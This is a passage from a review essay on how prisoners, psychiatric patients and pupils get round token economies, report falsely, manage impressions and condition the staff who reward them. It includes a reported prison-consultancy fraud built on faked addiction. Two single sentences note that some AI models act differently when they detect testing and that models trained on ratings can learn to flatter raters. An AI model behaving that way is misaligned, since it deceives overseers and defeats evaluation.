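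| 60 points per task, free | 28 | 78.1% |
| No points for these tasks | 12 | 65.0% |
| 60 points per task, free | 14 | 67.4% |
| 60 points per completed task | 177 | 94.1% |
| The same, after notice that the scheme would end | 7 | 93.7% |
| No points, after the token economy | 48 | 81.3% |

The rule clearly mattered. When Milan and colleagues raised the pay to 90 points or stopped it, they adjusted the pay for cleaning jobs so that a man could still earn the same total. The results therefore don't come from a change in how much he could earn. Raising the pay by half made no detectable difference, probably because most of the men were already doing nearly everything.

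In the first free phase, the men did 82 per cent of the tasks during the first half and 67 per cent during the second, which was about the level they had started at. In a two-week trial, free points would have seemed to work rather well. People who discover that they can get the reward without doing the tasks may take some time to act on it, so a new scheme can look more secure than it is.

Even then, the men kept doing about two thirds of their morning tasks. But at Anna, hospital work almost stopped when the women no longer had to do it for their tokens. The Draper tasks were things many people do unpaid, and an officer with a clipboard still came round each morning and praised the men. Theft or trade of tokens should therefore do less damage to bed-making at Draper than to paid jobs at Anna.

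These figures allow a rough estimate of how many men could have been getting round the rule during the final 177 days. Suppose that men with another source of points did 67 per cent of their tasks, as in the last free phase, and that everybody else did all of theirs. For the average to be 94 per cent, about 18 per cent of the men, or four out of 22, would have had another source. The real number was probably lower, since honest men miss some tasks too, but the estimate leaves out anyone who made another prisoner do his chores.

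The men do not seem to have become better at avoiding the work either. Fourteen of them lived on the block for all 177 days, and their performance did not differ significantly between the first half and the second. If they had been learning to get rewards in other ways, we would expect them to have done fewer tasks over time.

All of this depends on honest inspection. The officer did most of the weekday ratings, and he sometimes went easier on some men than on others. In 28 checks, he and a staff member rated the same men at the same time, and their agreement averaged 96 per cent. Milan and colleagues also compared mornings when each worked alone and found no systematic difference. The overall percentages are therefore unlikely to be badly wrong, though the officer could still have done a few men favours.

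### How well token economies worked elsewhere

Programmes in other institutions also improved behaviour. *Managing Prisons Effectively*, by Gendreau, Listwan and Kuhns, combined 20 studies of offenders in prisons, training schools, psychiatric units and other closed settings. Four fifths of the programmes were token economies. The target behaviours improved by an average of 66 per cent while the programmes were running, and only one study found no improvement. The average is crude because the studies covered only 364 people and Gendreau and his co-authors capped each gain at 100 per cent, which lowered nearly half of them.

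Faked work could inflate a figure like this, but theft and trade lower it. A prisoner who steals his points has less reason to do his tasks, so his record should get worse. Any theft and trade therefore made the improvements in these studies smaller than they would otherwise have been.

The best-known comparison of ward programmes is by Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz (1977), who followed three matched groups of 28 long-stay patients in Illinois. One group moved to a social-learning ward, which combined a token economy with systematic teaching of everyday and social skills. Another moved to a therapeutic community ward, where staff relied on group discussion and made clear that they expected patients to take responsibility. The third stayed in ordinary hospital care. The same staff worked on both new wards, so a difference between those wards cannot be due to better staff.

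More than nine in ten of the patients treated on the social-learning ward eventually left hospital and stayed out for at least 90 days, compared with about seven in ten from the therapeutic community and fewer than half from ordinary care. Most of those who left moved to supervised accommodation rather than homes of their own. The tokens were only one part of the social-learning programme, so its success cannot be attributed to them alone. But the programme had better results than both alternatives despite whatever the patients did to get round its rules.

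Reviews of the wider research have found that token economies can improve patients' behaviour in hospital. *A Review of Token Economy Treatment Programs for Psychiatric Inpatients*, which covered only studies with some form of control, concluded that tokens were most effective at changing work, personal care and some psychotic behaviour. Almost none of the studies examined how the tokens interacted with the patients' drugs. Dickerson and colleagues (2005) also judged token economies effective for people with schizophrenia, although much of the research was old and had methodological weaknesses.

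Hall and Baker (1973), in *Token economy systems*, surveyed British programmes by questionnaire and reported a relatively high rate of breakdown. They blamed, among other things, poor selection of patients, poorly chosen or untrained ward staff, psychologists with no clear role and uncooperative administrators. At Palo Alto, Atthowe also came to see that the staff could sabotage the programme at any time.

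Ordinary design faults can also make it look as if token systems don't work at all. Field and colleagues (2004) changed a points scheme for young people who had not responded to it, letting them exchange points twice a day instead of once and halving the number needed for a reward. The young people then earned rewards more often and had fewer episodes of severe misbehaviour. A manager who blamed the original failure on defiance or cheating would have missed this simple solution.

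Liberman did not list cheating among the reasons token economies declined, and it is not among the common criticisms that *Use of a token economy with seriously mentally ill patients* answers. Those critics said that token economies were ineffective, impractical, humiliating or abusive, that they neglected individual needs, and that their benefits did not carry over to other settings. The omission may mean that cheating seldom happened, or that nobody had measured it.

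### Whether the gains lasted

The evidence is much weaker once people leave the programme. At Draper, the men completed 86 per cent of their tasks in the first half of the period after the tokens ended and 77 per cent in the second half, so they were drifting back towards their starting level. Milan and colleagues expected this, because the experiment was designed to manage a cellblock rather than to change anyone permanently. Gendreau and colleagues advise prisons not to reward trivial behaviour, such as making a neat bed.

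Milan and colleagues also describe two related behavioural programmes that tracked people after release. At Walter Reed Army Hospital, soldiers with records of absence and other trouble learned practical and social skills. About 70 per cent of those followed up had completed their service or were still serving, compared with 28 per cent of similar soldiers who had received routine discipline or general psychiatric treatment. At the National Training School for Boys in Washington, a programme improved the boys' test scores. After release, they stayed out of trouble for longer than comparable boys, but their rate of reoffending was eventually about the national average.

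The inpatient review found that studies of preparing psychiatric patients for life outside hospital generally favoured tokens, but were poorly designed and had no systematic follow-up. In a Cochrane review, McMonagle and Sultana (2000) found only three randomised trials of token economies for schizophrenia, with 110 patients in total, and could not tell whether the benefits outlasted the programme. Paul and Lentz had better follow-up than most. Their released patients usually stayed in the community for the next 18 months, but here too the effect of the tokens cannot be separated from that of the teaching.

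Even someone who never cheated has less reason to make his bed once the points stop, so gaming isn't needed to explain why the gains fade.

### How much control a programme needs

Kazdin and Bootzin suggested that a ward might not need to prevent every case of circumvention for treatment to be effective. Results at Draper support this, because the men there did 94 per cent of their tasks under a system that its designers expected to make bootlegging harder but not to stop it.

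Leaks can weaken a token system. Roane and colleagues (2005) and Kodak and colleagues (2007) found that people may work less for a reward if they can also get it free at other times. A patient whose sister brings one packet of cigarettes at Christmas still has good reason to earn tokens in January, but if the sister brings a carton every week, the ward will have to offer something else the patient wants in exchange for tokens.

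Closing the remaining gaps also requires more administration and tighter restrictions. Draper needed a master sheet, a time clock, irregular rounds and a fresh set of accounts every morning for a couple of dozen men. On a hospital ward, complete control would mean confiscating the sister's cigarettes and stopping patients from giving each other presents. A hospital that wants its patients to live outside again has reason to tolerate some unearned rewards, since people outside give each other things all the time.

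The argument is about average results, but coercion needs a different standard. Gendreau and colleagues say that group rewards can work well, but warn staff to watch for influential prisoners who use pressure to control who gets them. The charts at Draper could not show whether some men were forcing others to make their beds, so staff would have had to ask the victims.

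## Satisfying the measure without the substance: false reports, staged symptoms and behaviour for observers

At Draper, staff inspected every chore before awarding points for it. Many reward schemes rely instead on what a subject says, how he appears in an interview, or what an observer happens to see during a visit. A subject can then produce the evidence without performing the behaviour. He does not need to steal or forge anything, because the controller believes he has earned the reward.

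### Paying children for what they say they did

In *Developing Correspondence between the Non-Verbal and Verbal Behavior of Preschool Children*, Risley and Hart (1968) rewarded two groups of six children for talking about their play. At the end of the day, the children told an adult which materials they had used during free play. At first, a child who reported using a particular material, such as blocks, got a snack whether or not the report was true.

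Giving the children food for what they said changed what they said but had little or no effect on what they played with. DiCola and Clayton (2017), in *Using Arbitrary Stimuli to Teach Say-Do Correspondence to Children with Autism*, summarise the result as an increase in saying even where doing did not increase. Operant theory predicts this, since talking earned the food.

Risley and Hart then changed the rule so that only true reports earned a snack. In one group, all the children began to use the chosen material. Risley and Hart repeated the two rules with a series of other materials. Eventually, more of the children in this group used the material even when they were rewarded for reports whether or not they were true, a rule that had failed at the start. What a child said at the end of one day now influenced what the child did the next, at least 22 hours later. Perhaps the children had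 come to expect that somebody would check.

The other six children instead made fewer claims when false ones stopped earning snacks. Their reports became accurate, but they still used the material only now and then. Later work with this group suggested that the method worked only if the children kept making claims, presumably because a child who no longer says she uses the blocks has no claim to live up to. Rewarding only true reports may therefore make subjects honest without getting them to do what the controller wants.

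### How much checking is enough

A controller who relies on reports can check some of them at random. Suppose a patient earns *r* tokens for reporting that she has made her bed, and staff check a proportion *p* of the beds. If they catch her lying, she loses the payment and pays a fine of *f* tokens. If she lies, she gains (1 − *p*)*r* − *pf* tokens on average. If she makes the bed, she gains *r* − *c*, where *c* is the value in tokens she places on avoiding the effort. Making the bed is the better choice only if *c* is less than *p*(*r* + *f*).

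With a payment of one token, a fine of one token and a check on one bed in four, that limit is half a token. A patient who would give up more than half a token to avoid making the bed does better by lying. Staff could raise the limit to one token by checking half the beds or by raising the fine to three tokens. If they never check, the limit is zero however much they pay, so a bigger reward gives a patient who is willing to lie no reason to make the bed.

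People lie less than the rewards for lying would suggest. In *Lying in children as a function of adult monitoring* (1990), a Virginia Tech thesis, 13 children picked pieces of food for a later snack and told an experimenter what they had picked. The experimenter then rewarded them for saying they had picked a food they had previously left alone. Eleven of the 13 stayed completely honest, and the children known for frequent lying were no less honest than the others. The study was small, but so were the earlier experiments it conflicts with, and it suggests that a scheme can reward reports without leading everyone to lie.

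Penalties for bad news seem to do more damage. In *Effects of Presenting and Removing Reinforcers on Verbal Correspondence*, Gomes, Kawakami and colleagues asked eight children which toys they had played with, and took away tokens when a child reported not having played with one. Four of the children began to claim falsely more often that they had played with a toy. Gomes and colleagues then had trouble restoring accurate reports, whether they fined false ones or rewarded true ones. If a ward fines patients for admitting to an unmade bed, some might learn to say they have made it, and they could keep saying so after the fines stop.

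One remedy is to reward honest reports separately. Stocco, Moline and Bowar (2021), in *Further evaluation of contingencies on lying about homework completion*, studied three participants who all lied about academic dishonesty. A praise-based package of the kind professionals recommend made no difference. When Stocco and colleagues explained the rules and gave tangible rewards for honest reports, all three became more honest, and two also cheated less. One participant's mother got similar results when she ran the procedure.

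*Increasing young children's honest reports and decreasing their transgressions* (2022) recommends rewarding children for being honest about breaking rules before trying to reduce the rule-breaking. When researchers did this, all the children came to break the rules less and stayed honest about it when they did. At first, this method rewards children who misbehave and admit it, which some parents may find hard to accept. But it lets parents learn how often the misbehaviour happens, which they need to know before they can tell whether anything reduces it.

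Adults can also ask other subjects about a subject's behaviour. Achievement Place was a group home in Kansas where boys who had been in trouble with the law earned points for good behaviour. Fixsen, Phillips and Wolf (1972) studied the boys' reports on their own room-cleaning and on each other's, and found that the reports became more reliable once agreement earned points. Boys who share a house see things that staff miss, so their reports could supplement inspection with little extra work. But reliability here means agreement between reports, and two friends can agree that a dirty room is clean, so an adult still has to inspect some of the rooms.

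This research leaves open whether people who learn to report accurately in one setting do so elsewhere. Inmates trained to report their chores honestly, for example, might not be as honest with a parole officer. *A review of correspondence training* (2002) reports that early training often improved the match between words and deeds, but that the improvement did not reliably extend to new cases, and that researchers nearly abandoned the subject after 1992. In *Further Refinements and Applications of Say-Do Correspondence Training*, Henninger-McMahon (2021) reviewed the single-case experiments and found that many lacked the rigour or the data to establish an effect with confidence.

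### Looking ill enough to stay in hospital

Somebody can check a report about a bed by going to look at it. It is harder for psychiatrists to judge how ill a person is, because much of their evidence is what the person says and does in front of them. In the 1960s many clinicians thought that long-stay patients with schizophrenia were too disturbed to manage the impression they made. The American psychologists Benjamin and Dorothea Braginsky tested this assumption.

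For their 1967 experiment, they chose 30 men with schizophrenia who had spent years in hospital and lived on open wards, where patients had more freedom than on locked ones. On the way to a short interview, an assistant told each man what it was for. Ten heard that it would help decide whether they were ready for discharge, ten that it would help decide whether they belonged on an open or a locked ward, and ten only that the interviewer wanted to know how they were feeling and getting on. Three psychiatrists, who did not know what the men had been told, listened to recordings of the interviews and rated how ill each man was and how much supervision he needed.

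The psychiatrists judged the men who thought their place on the open ward was at stake to be less ill, and less in need of supervision, than the men in the other two groups, which did not differ from each other. The Braginskys had expected this because they thought many long-stay patients were comfortable on an open ward and wanted to stay there. Such a patient could lose his place by seeming well enough to go home or ill enough to lock up, so it made sense for him to look ill in an interview about discharge and well in one about the open ward.

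The results from the ten men who heard nothing about consequences are the most troubling for ordinary psychiatry. These men appeared as ill as those who faced discharge, possibly because they suspected that any interview about their health could lead to discharge. If so, a psychiatrist cannot get a neutral picture simply by not mentioning the consequences, since patients will guess at them.

The interviews alone don't show that the patients were acting deliberately, because a man who has lived in hospital for years might be frightened by talk of discharge and appear more disturbed without trying to. An experiment that Braginsky had published with Martin Grosse and Kenneth Ring in 1966 makes fear less likely to be the full explanation. Patients answered true-or-false questions about themselves. The experimenters told some of them that answering "true" to many questions was a sign of serious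 mental illness and a longer stay, and told others that it was a sign of self-knowledge and an earlier release.

Long-stay patients answered "true" more often when they thought it would mark them as ill, while newly admitted patients did so more often when they thought it would get them out. Both versions had the same questions, so the patients must have been responding to what they had heard about the answers. Fear of discharge might partly explain the long-stay patients' answers, but not why the newcomers tried to look well.

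Not every patient could or would do this. *Psychological deficit versus impression management in schizophrenic word association performance* compared 20 patients who tended to present themselves as healthy with 20 who tended to present themselves as sick. The researchers told patients different things about what answers on a word-association test meant. The "healthy presenters" changed their answers as predicted and the "sick presenters" did not, so the researchers concluded that impression management depends heavily on how ill a person seems. This is somewhat circular, because a patient deliberately trying to seem ill would also count as a sick presenter. Later researchers have mostly accepted a moderate version of the Braginskys' claim. *The Relationship between Insight and Social Skill* (2021), for example, cites their work and two other experiments as evidence that people with severe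 mental illness can manage impressions, particularly to achieve specific goals.

The patients may still have been ill, since a person can hear voices every day and know when it would be unwise to mention them. But a hospital that uses psychiatrists' impressions to decide who gets freedom or shelter rewards patients for making the right impression, and it should expect those who can do so to try.

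### Feigning addiction to leave prison early

The long-stay men in the Braginskys' experiment could remain in hospital by seeming ill, whereas seeming ill can help people leave American federal prisons early. The Bureau of Prisons runs a 500-hour treatment course called the Residential Drug Abuse Program (RDAP). Applicants need a diagnosable and verifiable drug or alcohol disorder, and those who complete the course can qualify for release up to 12 months early. Ankney, in *Scammers Deprive Prisoners with Legitimate Substance Abuse Problems of BOP Drug Treatment*, adds that the early release is for people with nonviolent convictions, who must show evidence of a problem in the year before their arrest.

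According to WHDH's *Man who helped inmates game prison drug program gets 6 years*, Tony Pham completed the programme while serving three years for an earlier fraud involving online sales of dietary supplements. From September 2012, while still living in a halfway house, he helped run RDAP Law Consultants, a Michigan company that emailed and telephoned defendants and prisoners and offered, for a fee, to help them qualify for the programme.

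The IRS's *Prison consultant sentenced to six years* (2021) reports that Pham knew many of the clients did not abuse drugs or alcohol, and coached them to feign or exaggerate a disorder and lie to the Bureau of Prisons. Prosecutors said the advice included turning up drunk on the first day in prison and faking withdrawal symptoms afterwards. The company earned at least $2,628,137 in fees by January 2019.

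That month a grand jury in Connecticut indicted Pham and two colleagues, Samuel Copenhaver and Constance Moerland (Department of Justice, *Operators of Prison Consultation Company Charged*, 2019). All three pleaded guilty. Moerland faced up to five years in prison (Department of Justice, *Prison Consultant Pleads Guilty to Participating in Conspiracy*, 2019). In December 2021 a judge sentenced Pham to six years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release.

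The fees allow a rough guess at how many people were involved. Ankney says that prison consultants charge thousands of dollars. If the average client paid $5,000, the company had about 525 clients in a little over six years, or roughly 80 a year. About 15,600 prisoners took part in RDAP in 2018, so even if every client got in, the company's clients would have made up only about half of one per cent of participants. At $2,000 each, the figure would be a little over one per cent. The total could be a good deal higher, because other consultants may have sold similar advice and prisoners can pass it on for free, but it would have to be many times higher before fakers made up a large part of the programme.

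Those who did get in took places from others, since thousands of prisoners were on the waiting list. They may also have made the treatment look more effective than it was. A man who never had a drug problem is unlikely to relapse after release. If he attends all 500 hours, he adds one completed course and one apparent recovery to the records, although the programme had nothing to treat. An evaluator assessing RDAP would need to exclude people like him, but his file would contain medical evidence that he needed treatment.

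A patient who lies about making her bed could have earned her token honestly, but someone without an addiction has no honest way to earn this reward. Checking what he does on the course more closely would not help, since he may well do everything the staff ask. The weak point is admission, when the Bureau has to establish how much an applicant drank or used drugs before his arrest, and much of the evidence may come from him or from people who know him.

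RDAP has become less unusual since the indictment. *New indictment exposes underbelly of federal RDAP program* (2019) described it as the only long-standing federal programme that let prisoners shorten their sentences through rehabilitation, and welcomed the First Step Act, passed in December 2018. The law lets many federal prisoners earn credits towards earlier release through approved programmes and work, whether or not they have an addiction. A prisoner who only wants to go home sooner now has an honest alternative to faking an addiction. But RDAP continues, and a prisoner who qualifies for both can benefit from both, so there is still a reason to fake.

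### Behaving well for the observer

Subjects may also do what the controller wants only while someone is watching. In a classroom study published in 1969, an observer's return to the room made pupils study more, although the observer was there only to measure their behaviour. This happened during a baseline phase, when the researchers were not yet rewarding the pupils for studying.

This can mislead researchers in either direction. Suppose a class studies for 50 per cent of the time when unobserved and 70 per cent when observed. If an observer is present from the start and a reward scheme then raises the figure to 80 per cent, the scheme appears to have added 10 points, but nobody knows how much the pupils study once the observer leaves. If the observer arrives on the same day as the rewards, the 20 points that came from being watched would appear to be part of the scheme's effect.

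Someone who has earned rewards only when an observer was present has good reason to treat the observer as a sign that good behaviour will be rewarded. Behaviourists call such a sign a discriminative stimulus. People can respond to it without planning to deceive anyone, as drivers do when they slow down near a speed camera. Some AI models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

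Being watched can also change what people report about themselves. In *Audience Control over Children's Honest Reports* (2022), four children played a computer game in which they shot at a target and then reported whether they had hit it. They systematically reported misses as hits when they were alone, but reported their misses accurately when an adult sat in the room and watched. The researchers alternated the two conditions with the same children, so differences between children can't explain the result.

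*The Truth About Lying*, a post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, suggests that children might hide mistakes because adults have punished them for admitting errors, particularly at school, or never rewarded them for it. If so, having an adult in the room makes lying pointless, since the adult has seen the mistake, but gives the child no new reason to be honest when alone.

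Observers also react to being watched. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, two assessors, each using a slightly different version of the coding rules, checked the work of people recording behaviour. When the observers knew which assessor would check them, they agreed more closely with that assessor than with the other. Their agreement was lower when they did not know about the check. High agreement during an announced check is therefore weak evidence that the records are equally good on other days, so it helped that the Draper researchers also compared mornings when each rater worked alone.

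### Rewarding what is left behind

One way round this problem is to reward a physical result that lasts, such as a made bed, clean dishes or a finished worksheet. Behaviour analysts call this a permanent product. An attendant can inspect a bed at any time, so the patient gains nothing by working only when the attendant is nearby. A second person can also check the same bed later, which isn't possible with unrecorded behaviour such as a pupil paying attention in class.

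The method can work well in schools, where teachers may otherwise reward children for looking busy. Ayllon and Roberts (1974) rewarded five disruptive boys for accurate work in reading, but not directly for sitting still or keeping quiet. Their reading improved and their disruptive behaviour fell sharply. A boy can look at a page without reading it, but he will struggle to answer questions about it correctly unless he has read it or can see his neighbour's answers.

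Much of what hospitals, schools and prisons want to change leaves nothing to inspect afterwards. This is true of a conversation between two withdrawn patients, kindness to a cellmate, or the absence of a delusion. Staff who want to reward these things have to witness them or accept someone's word, which brings back the problems of observation and false reports.

A patient can stop talking about a delusion and still believe it. In 1972 Wincze, Leitenberg and Agras gave tokens to long-stay patients with paranoid schizophrenia for talking without mentioning their delusions. Most talked less about them in the sessions where doing so earned tokens, but little of the change carried over to other settings. The patients may have kept their beliefs and learned where not to express them. That could still be useful, since a man who can keep quiet about his delusions in a shop or at work will find it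 easier to live outside hospital. But a psychiatrist would learn less by asking him whether he still held them than before the tokens began.

Controllers sometimes reward a visible sign of what they want. A ward could give patients tokens for greeting each other, because greetings are easier to count than friendships. This may be a sensible place to start with someone who has not spoken to anyone for months. But the patient may learn to say good morning to 20 people and then sit alone for the rest of the day, which earns as many tokens as making a friend.

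Consequences can depend only on what is recorded, so a larger reward helps only to the extent that the record is accurate. Staff who inspect beds can reasonably hope that paying more for made beds will produce more of them. If Congress let prisoners who complete the Residential Drug Abuse Program (RDAP) leave two years early instead of one, more prisoners with addictions would probably apply, but so would more prisoners without them, and the Bureau of Prisons would be no better able to tell them apart.

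## Subjects who condition the people who reward them

An attendant who can see exactly how well a bed is made may still stop insisting on it, because the patient can reward or punish her decisions. For example, she might refuse a patient a token because the sheets are loose, and the patient might shout at her for ten minutes. The next day she accepts the same loose sheets, the patient thanks her and the morning goes quietly. Operant theory predicts that the attendant will refuse less often if shouting regularly follows a refusal.

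Attention, quiet and gratitude matter to people who work with the same patients or pupils all day. A subject has to supply these selectively to change what a controller does, because a patient who is equally pleasant however she is treated gives the attendant no reason to be lenient. If shouting has brought her tokens before, she will probably shout more, even if she has no plan and hasn't worked out why. AI models trained on people's ratings can similarly learn to flatter their raters.

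This kind of pressure is countercontrol in Skinner's sense when it weakens control that the subject finds aversive. But a subject can also use it on someone she likes, to get more of a reward she enjoys.

### Pupils who set out to change their teachers

Most classroom research has looked at what teachers do to pupils. Good remarked in *Teacher Expectations and Student Perceptions* (1981) that little of it had examined how pupils alter or control what teachers expect of them. In the early 1970s, a few American researchers had changed the pupils and recorded what the teachers did.

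Klein (1971), the largest of the early experiments, used 24 guest teachers who did not know they were in a study. Klein told their classes to behave positively, negatively or normally, and the teachers tended to behave more positively towards a positive class and more negatively towards a negative one. But a guest has no history with the class and may be easier to influence than its regular teacher. The textbook chapter *Teachers, Students, and Teaching* cites some classes' treatment of substitutes as an example of how much trouble pupils can cause a teacher who has little recourse. Klein's students also followed their instructions whatever the teacher did, so the experiment shows that teachers react to a class's mood, but not that a class can make one way of teaching more frequent by rewarding it.

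Graubard, Rosenberg and Miller (1971) taught seven special-education pupils in California, aged 12 to 15, to reinforce the teachers of their ordinary classes. The pupils practised smiling, making eye contact and sitting up straight, and learned to tell a teacher that they worked better when praised. They also learned to look away during a scolding, and to ask for another explanation of something they already understood and then exclaim that it finally made sense.

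Graubard and colleagues counted positive and negative contacts between the teachers and these pupils. Over about five weeks, positive contacts increased and negative ones decreased, but some of the gain disappeared when the pupils stopped reinforcing the teachers. This resembles the reversals at Anna, with the teachers in the place of the patients. In a 1974 article in *Psychology Today*, Gray, Graubard and Rosenberg wrote that most of the teachers thought the pupils, rather than they themselves, had changed.

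The teachers had a point, because the pupils were also turning up early and asking for extra work, which most teachers would praise without any conditioning. Nobody can separate the effect of the well-timed smiles from the effect of better behaviour. The study also had only seven pupils and no long follow-up.

Sherman and Cormier (1974) arranged, without the teacher's knowledge, for two disruptive fifth-graders to behave better, and measured what the teacher said to them. As the pupils improved, a larger share of the teacher's remarks to them followed appropriate behaviour. The teacher did not know about the arrangement, so a wish to please the researchers is unlikely to explain the change. However, the study included only one teacher and two children, and its measure turned out to have a flaw.

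### Whether the teachers had changed

Craigie and Garcia (1978), in *Effects of Child Behavior Change on Teacher Verbal Behavior*, ran a similar experiment with six boys and their two teachers. Each boy received placebo therapy, then rewards for improved behaviour, then the placebo again. The placebo was included because teachers might treat a boy differently merely because they have heard he is getting help. When the boys behaved better, the teachers rated them moderately higher, and the percentage of the teachers' remarks that followed good behaviour rose sharply.

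Craigie and Garcia found that most of this rise occurred because there was more good behaviour to comment on. Suppose a boy does 100 things in a morning, half of them acceptable, and his teacher comments on one in five of each kind. The teacher makes ten comments on good behaviour and ten on bad, so 50 per cent follow good behaviour. If the boy improves until 80 of the 100 things are acceptable, the teacher makes 16 comments on good behaviour and four on bad, and the figure rises to 80 per cent even though the teacher still comments on one in five of each kind. To detect a change in the teacher, a researcher has to measure how often the teacher responds to each kind of behaviour when it occurs.

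The same criticism applies to Sherman and Cormier, who had used this percentage as their main measure. Craigie and Garcia also saw no sign that the boys' improvement had reinforced anything the teachers did. They attributed this to the design, since the boys improved on the researchers' schedule regardless of how the teachers treated them. Teachers may well find a well-behaved pupil rewarding, but the reward can make a particular action by the teacher more frequent only if it follows that action.

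Teaching the pupils to do this deliberately is harder than the California project suggests. In *Improving Social Interactions Between Learning Disabled Adolescents and Teachers*, Gorney-Krupsaw, Atwater and colleagues (1981) taught six boys at a Kansas junior high school to start friendly exchanges, respond to requests and ask for individual help. The researchers hoped that training a few pupils would be cheaper than training every teacher those pupils met.

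The boys managed all three in training but used them inconsistently in class. Their teachers rated their behaviour as more appropriate, but had signed a form describing the project and may have expected an improvement. The boys got no more positive attention than before, though negative exchanges with teachers became less common and neutral ones more common. That is a worthwhile gain for boys whom teachers often tell off, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they were misbehaving less.

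These experiments give fairly good evidence that teachers respond to how pupils behave. They give much weaker evidence that pupils can use selective rewards to change a teacher's habits, and no evidence that such a change lasts.

### The coercive cycle

Pupils may have more success with unpleasant behavior. From observing families, Gerald Patterson worked out a coercive cycle in which a child's outbursts and a parent's concessions can strengthen each other. A mother tells her son to turn off the television. He screams, she says he can watch for another half-hour, and he stops screaming.

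When a boy screams at a demand and his mother gives in, both escape something unpleasant. He escapes the demand, so he is more likely to scream at the next one, and she escapes the screaming, so she is more likely to give in again. Each has negatively reinforced the other's behavior, and the pattern can persist even though neither enjoys it. If she tries to hold out but gives in when he throws a plate, she has rewarded him for throwing it.

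The boy's scream meets Delprato's definition of countercontrol because it punishes her for making demands. It does reward her, but for giving in.

*Classroom Influences on Aggressive and Disruptive Behaviors of Students* (Shores, Gunter and colleagues, 1993) applies the same idea to teachers of children with emotional and behavioural disorders. In a good exchange, the teacher asks for something, the pupil does it and the teacher praises him, so each rewards the other. In a coercive one, the pupil answers the request with disruption and the teacher responds with a threat, which gives both a reason to avoid the next exchange.

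In the classrooms that Shores and colleagues observed, negative exchanges took up 22 per cent of the time and positive ones 3 per cent. Pupils received something like praise between once every 15 minutes and once every two hours, depending on the group. When pupils they considered aggressive raised their hands, teachers responded less than a fifth of the time. Those pupils also received between six and 20 times as many negative consequences as other children, so their teachers were not just giving in.

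Two of the teachers agreed to praise a particular child every three minutes, whatever he was doing. One never kept this up for more than two days in a row, but the other managed six consecutive days, and the child was less disruptive on those days than at any other time. Shores and colleagues had found that teachers struggle to be positive towards a pupil who has just misbehaved. If so, a disruptive pupil may be training his teacher to withhold the praise that would help him.

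### Adults who avoid the difficult lesson

The best experimental evidence that subjects can make a controller lower demands comes from Carr, Taylor and Robinson, *The Effects of Severe Behavior Problems in Children on the Teaching Behavior of Adults* (1991). They asked 12 adults to teach four pairs of children. One child in each pair had tantrums, attacked people or injured themselves when an adult tried to teach them, but not at other times. The other child seldom did any of this.

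In one experiment, adults taught children with behaviour problems less often than other children. When they taught a child with behaviour problems, they used a narrower range of tasks, mostly ones that set off fewer outbursts. Shores and colleagues interpret this as adults setting easier work to escape the disruption. Children can also punish teaching without outbursts. Davis (1992) cites the same experiment as evidence that people who very often fail to respond to simple instructions effectively punish the teacher for giving them.

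The adults' choices fit the coercive cycle, but the study included only eight children, and the two groups differed in more than their tantrums. An adult might also have dropped a task because the child was learning nothing from it. A stronger test would have an actor throw tantrums over a randomly chosen subset of tasks. If adults gradually abandoned those tasks, the tantrums would have to be the reason.

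Pupils in ordinary schools can have a similar effect on their teachers. *Implementing the LifeSkills Training drug prevention program* (2008) reports that pupils often misbehaved during lessons in a drug-prevention course, especially in large classes and during discussions and practice. Some teachers responded by avoiding the interactive exercises, so pupils who did not want to act out refusing a cigarette got their way, perhaps without intending to. A head teacher who asked only whether the lesson had taken place would not learn that the exercises had been left out.

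Teachers of large combined classes shared the work where they could, with one teaching while the other watched the pupils' behaviour. This makes sense if the problem is that enforcement is unpleasant, because the person teaching no longer has to choose between keeping order and finishing the exercise.

### Prisoners and officers

In the introduction to their report on Draper, Milan and colleagues wrote that prisoners under punitive regimes get around control by deceiving staff, coercing other prisoners and, in some instances, using "elaborate shaping procedures" on officers. Shaping means rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to what one wants. A prisoner might be friendly and helpful when an officer overlooks his coming back two minutes late, then only when the officer overlooks five minutes, then ten.

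Milan and colleagues had spent more than a year on a cellblock, and the idea is plausible, since an officer who has to get through a shift with a couple of dozen men has good reason to value their cooperation. But they gave only a description, without a count of cases or an example, and it was about prisons in general rather than the men in their token economy.

The existing records could have shown whether prisoners influenced the officer who did most of the ratings, because on some mornings a staff member rated the same men. If a prisoner had won the officer over, the officer's ratings of him should have been higher than the staff member's, and the gap should have grown over the months. The two raters agreed closely on average, so favouritism across the whole block is unlikely, but the average could hide one or two favourites.

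### Telling earned rewards from lowered standards

A pupil who works harder after being praised for hard work is influencing his teacher, and nobody should want to stop him. This influence becomes a problem when the teacher lowers the standard because enforcing it has become unpleasant, which can be called capture of the controller. The same principles of reinforcement explain both cases, and the records of rewards may look the same too.

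Suppose a pupil hands in 20 worksheets a month and the teacher gives a star for each good one. At first he earns eight stars a month. The table shows three ways he could get to 14.

| What changes | Good worksheets | Stars for good ones | Stars for poor ones | Total stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The pupil works harder | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| The teacher starts to pass poor work | 8 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
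| The teacher sets easier worksheets | 14 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The star total is the same whether the teacher passes poor work or sets easier worksheets. A second marker who has never met the pupil would catch the teacher who passes poor work, because that marker would award only eight stars. But marking the same sheets again would not reveal that they had become easier. To detect that, someone has to give the pupil a test of fixed difficulty from time to time or compare the worksheets themselves. The adults in the experiment by Carr and colleagues changed which tasks they taught, so a check on marking alone would have missed the change.

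Teachers may also lower their standards without having been conditioned by their pupils. Good describes some teachers who praise weak pupils for marginal or even wrong answers, and attributes this to too much sympathy. Good thought that such praise teaches pupils that effort makes no difference, so it may harm them whatever the teacher's motive. A sympathetic teacher might praise every weak pupil this way from the first day of term. If the pupils had trained the teacher, we would expect the leniency to develop gradually, mainly towards those who sulked or made a scene when corrected.

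The timing of concessions would therefore be useful evidence, but an experiment would be better. A school could have someone else mark a pupil's work and tell him when it isn't good enough, so that his teacher no longer has to argue with him. If the teacher then started setting harder work again, the arguments had probably been keeping the standard down.

Sometimes the teacher is right to give way. Shores and colleagues describe a pupil who became less disruptive once his teacher gave him the information he needed before asking a question. Some of his disruption may have been a way to escape questions he could not answer. A teacher who makes the work easier for a pupil like this has correctly learned from his outbursts that it was too hard. To check whether a pupil really needs easier work, the teacher could give him the harder work again with proper help. If he can do it and is still disruptive,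 the easier work was probably a concession to his behavior.

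## Refusal, collective resistance and lawsuits: the START prison programme

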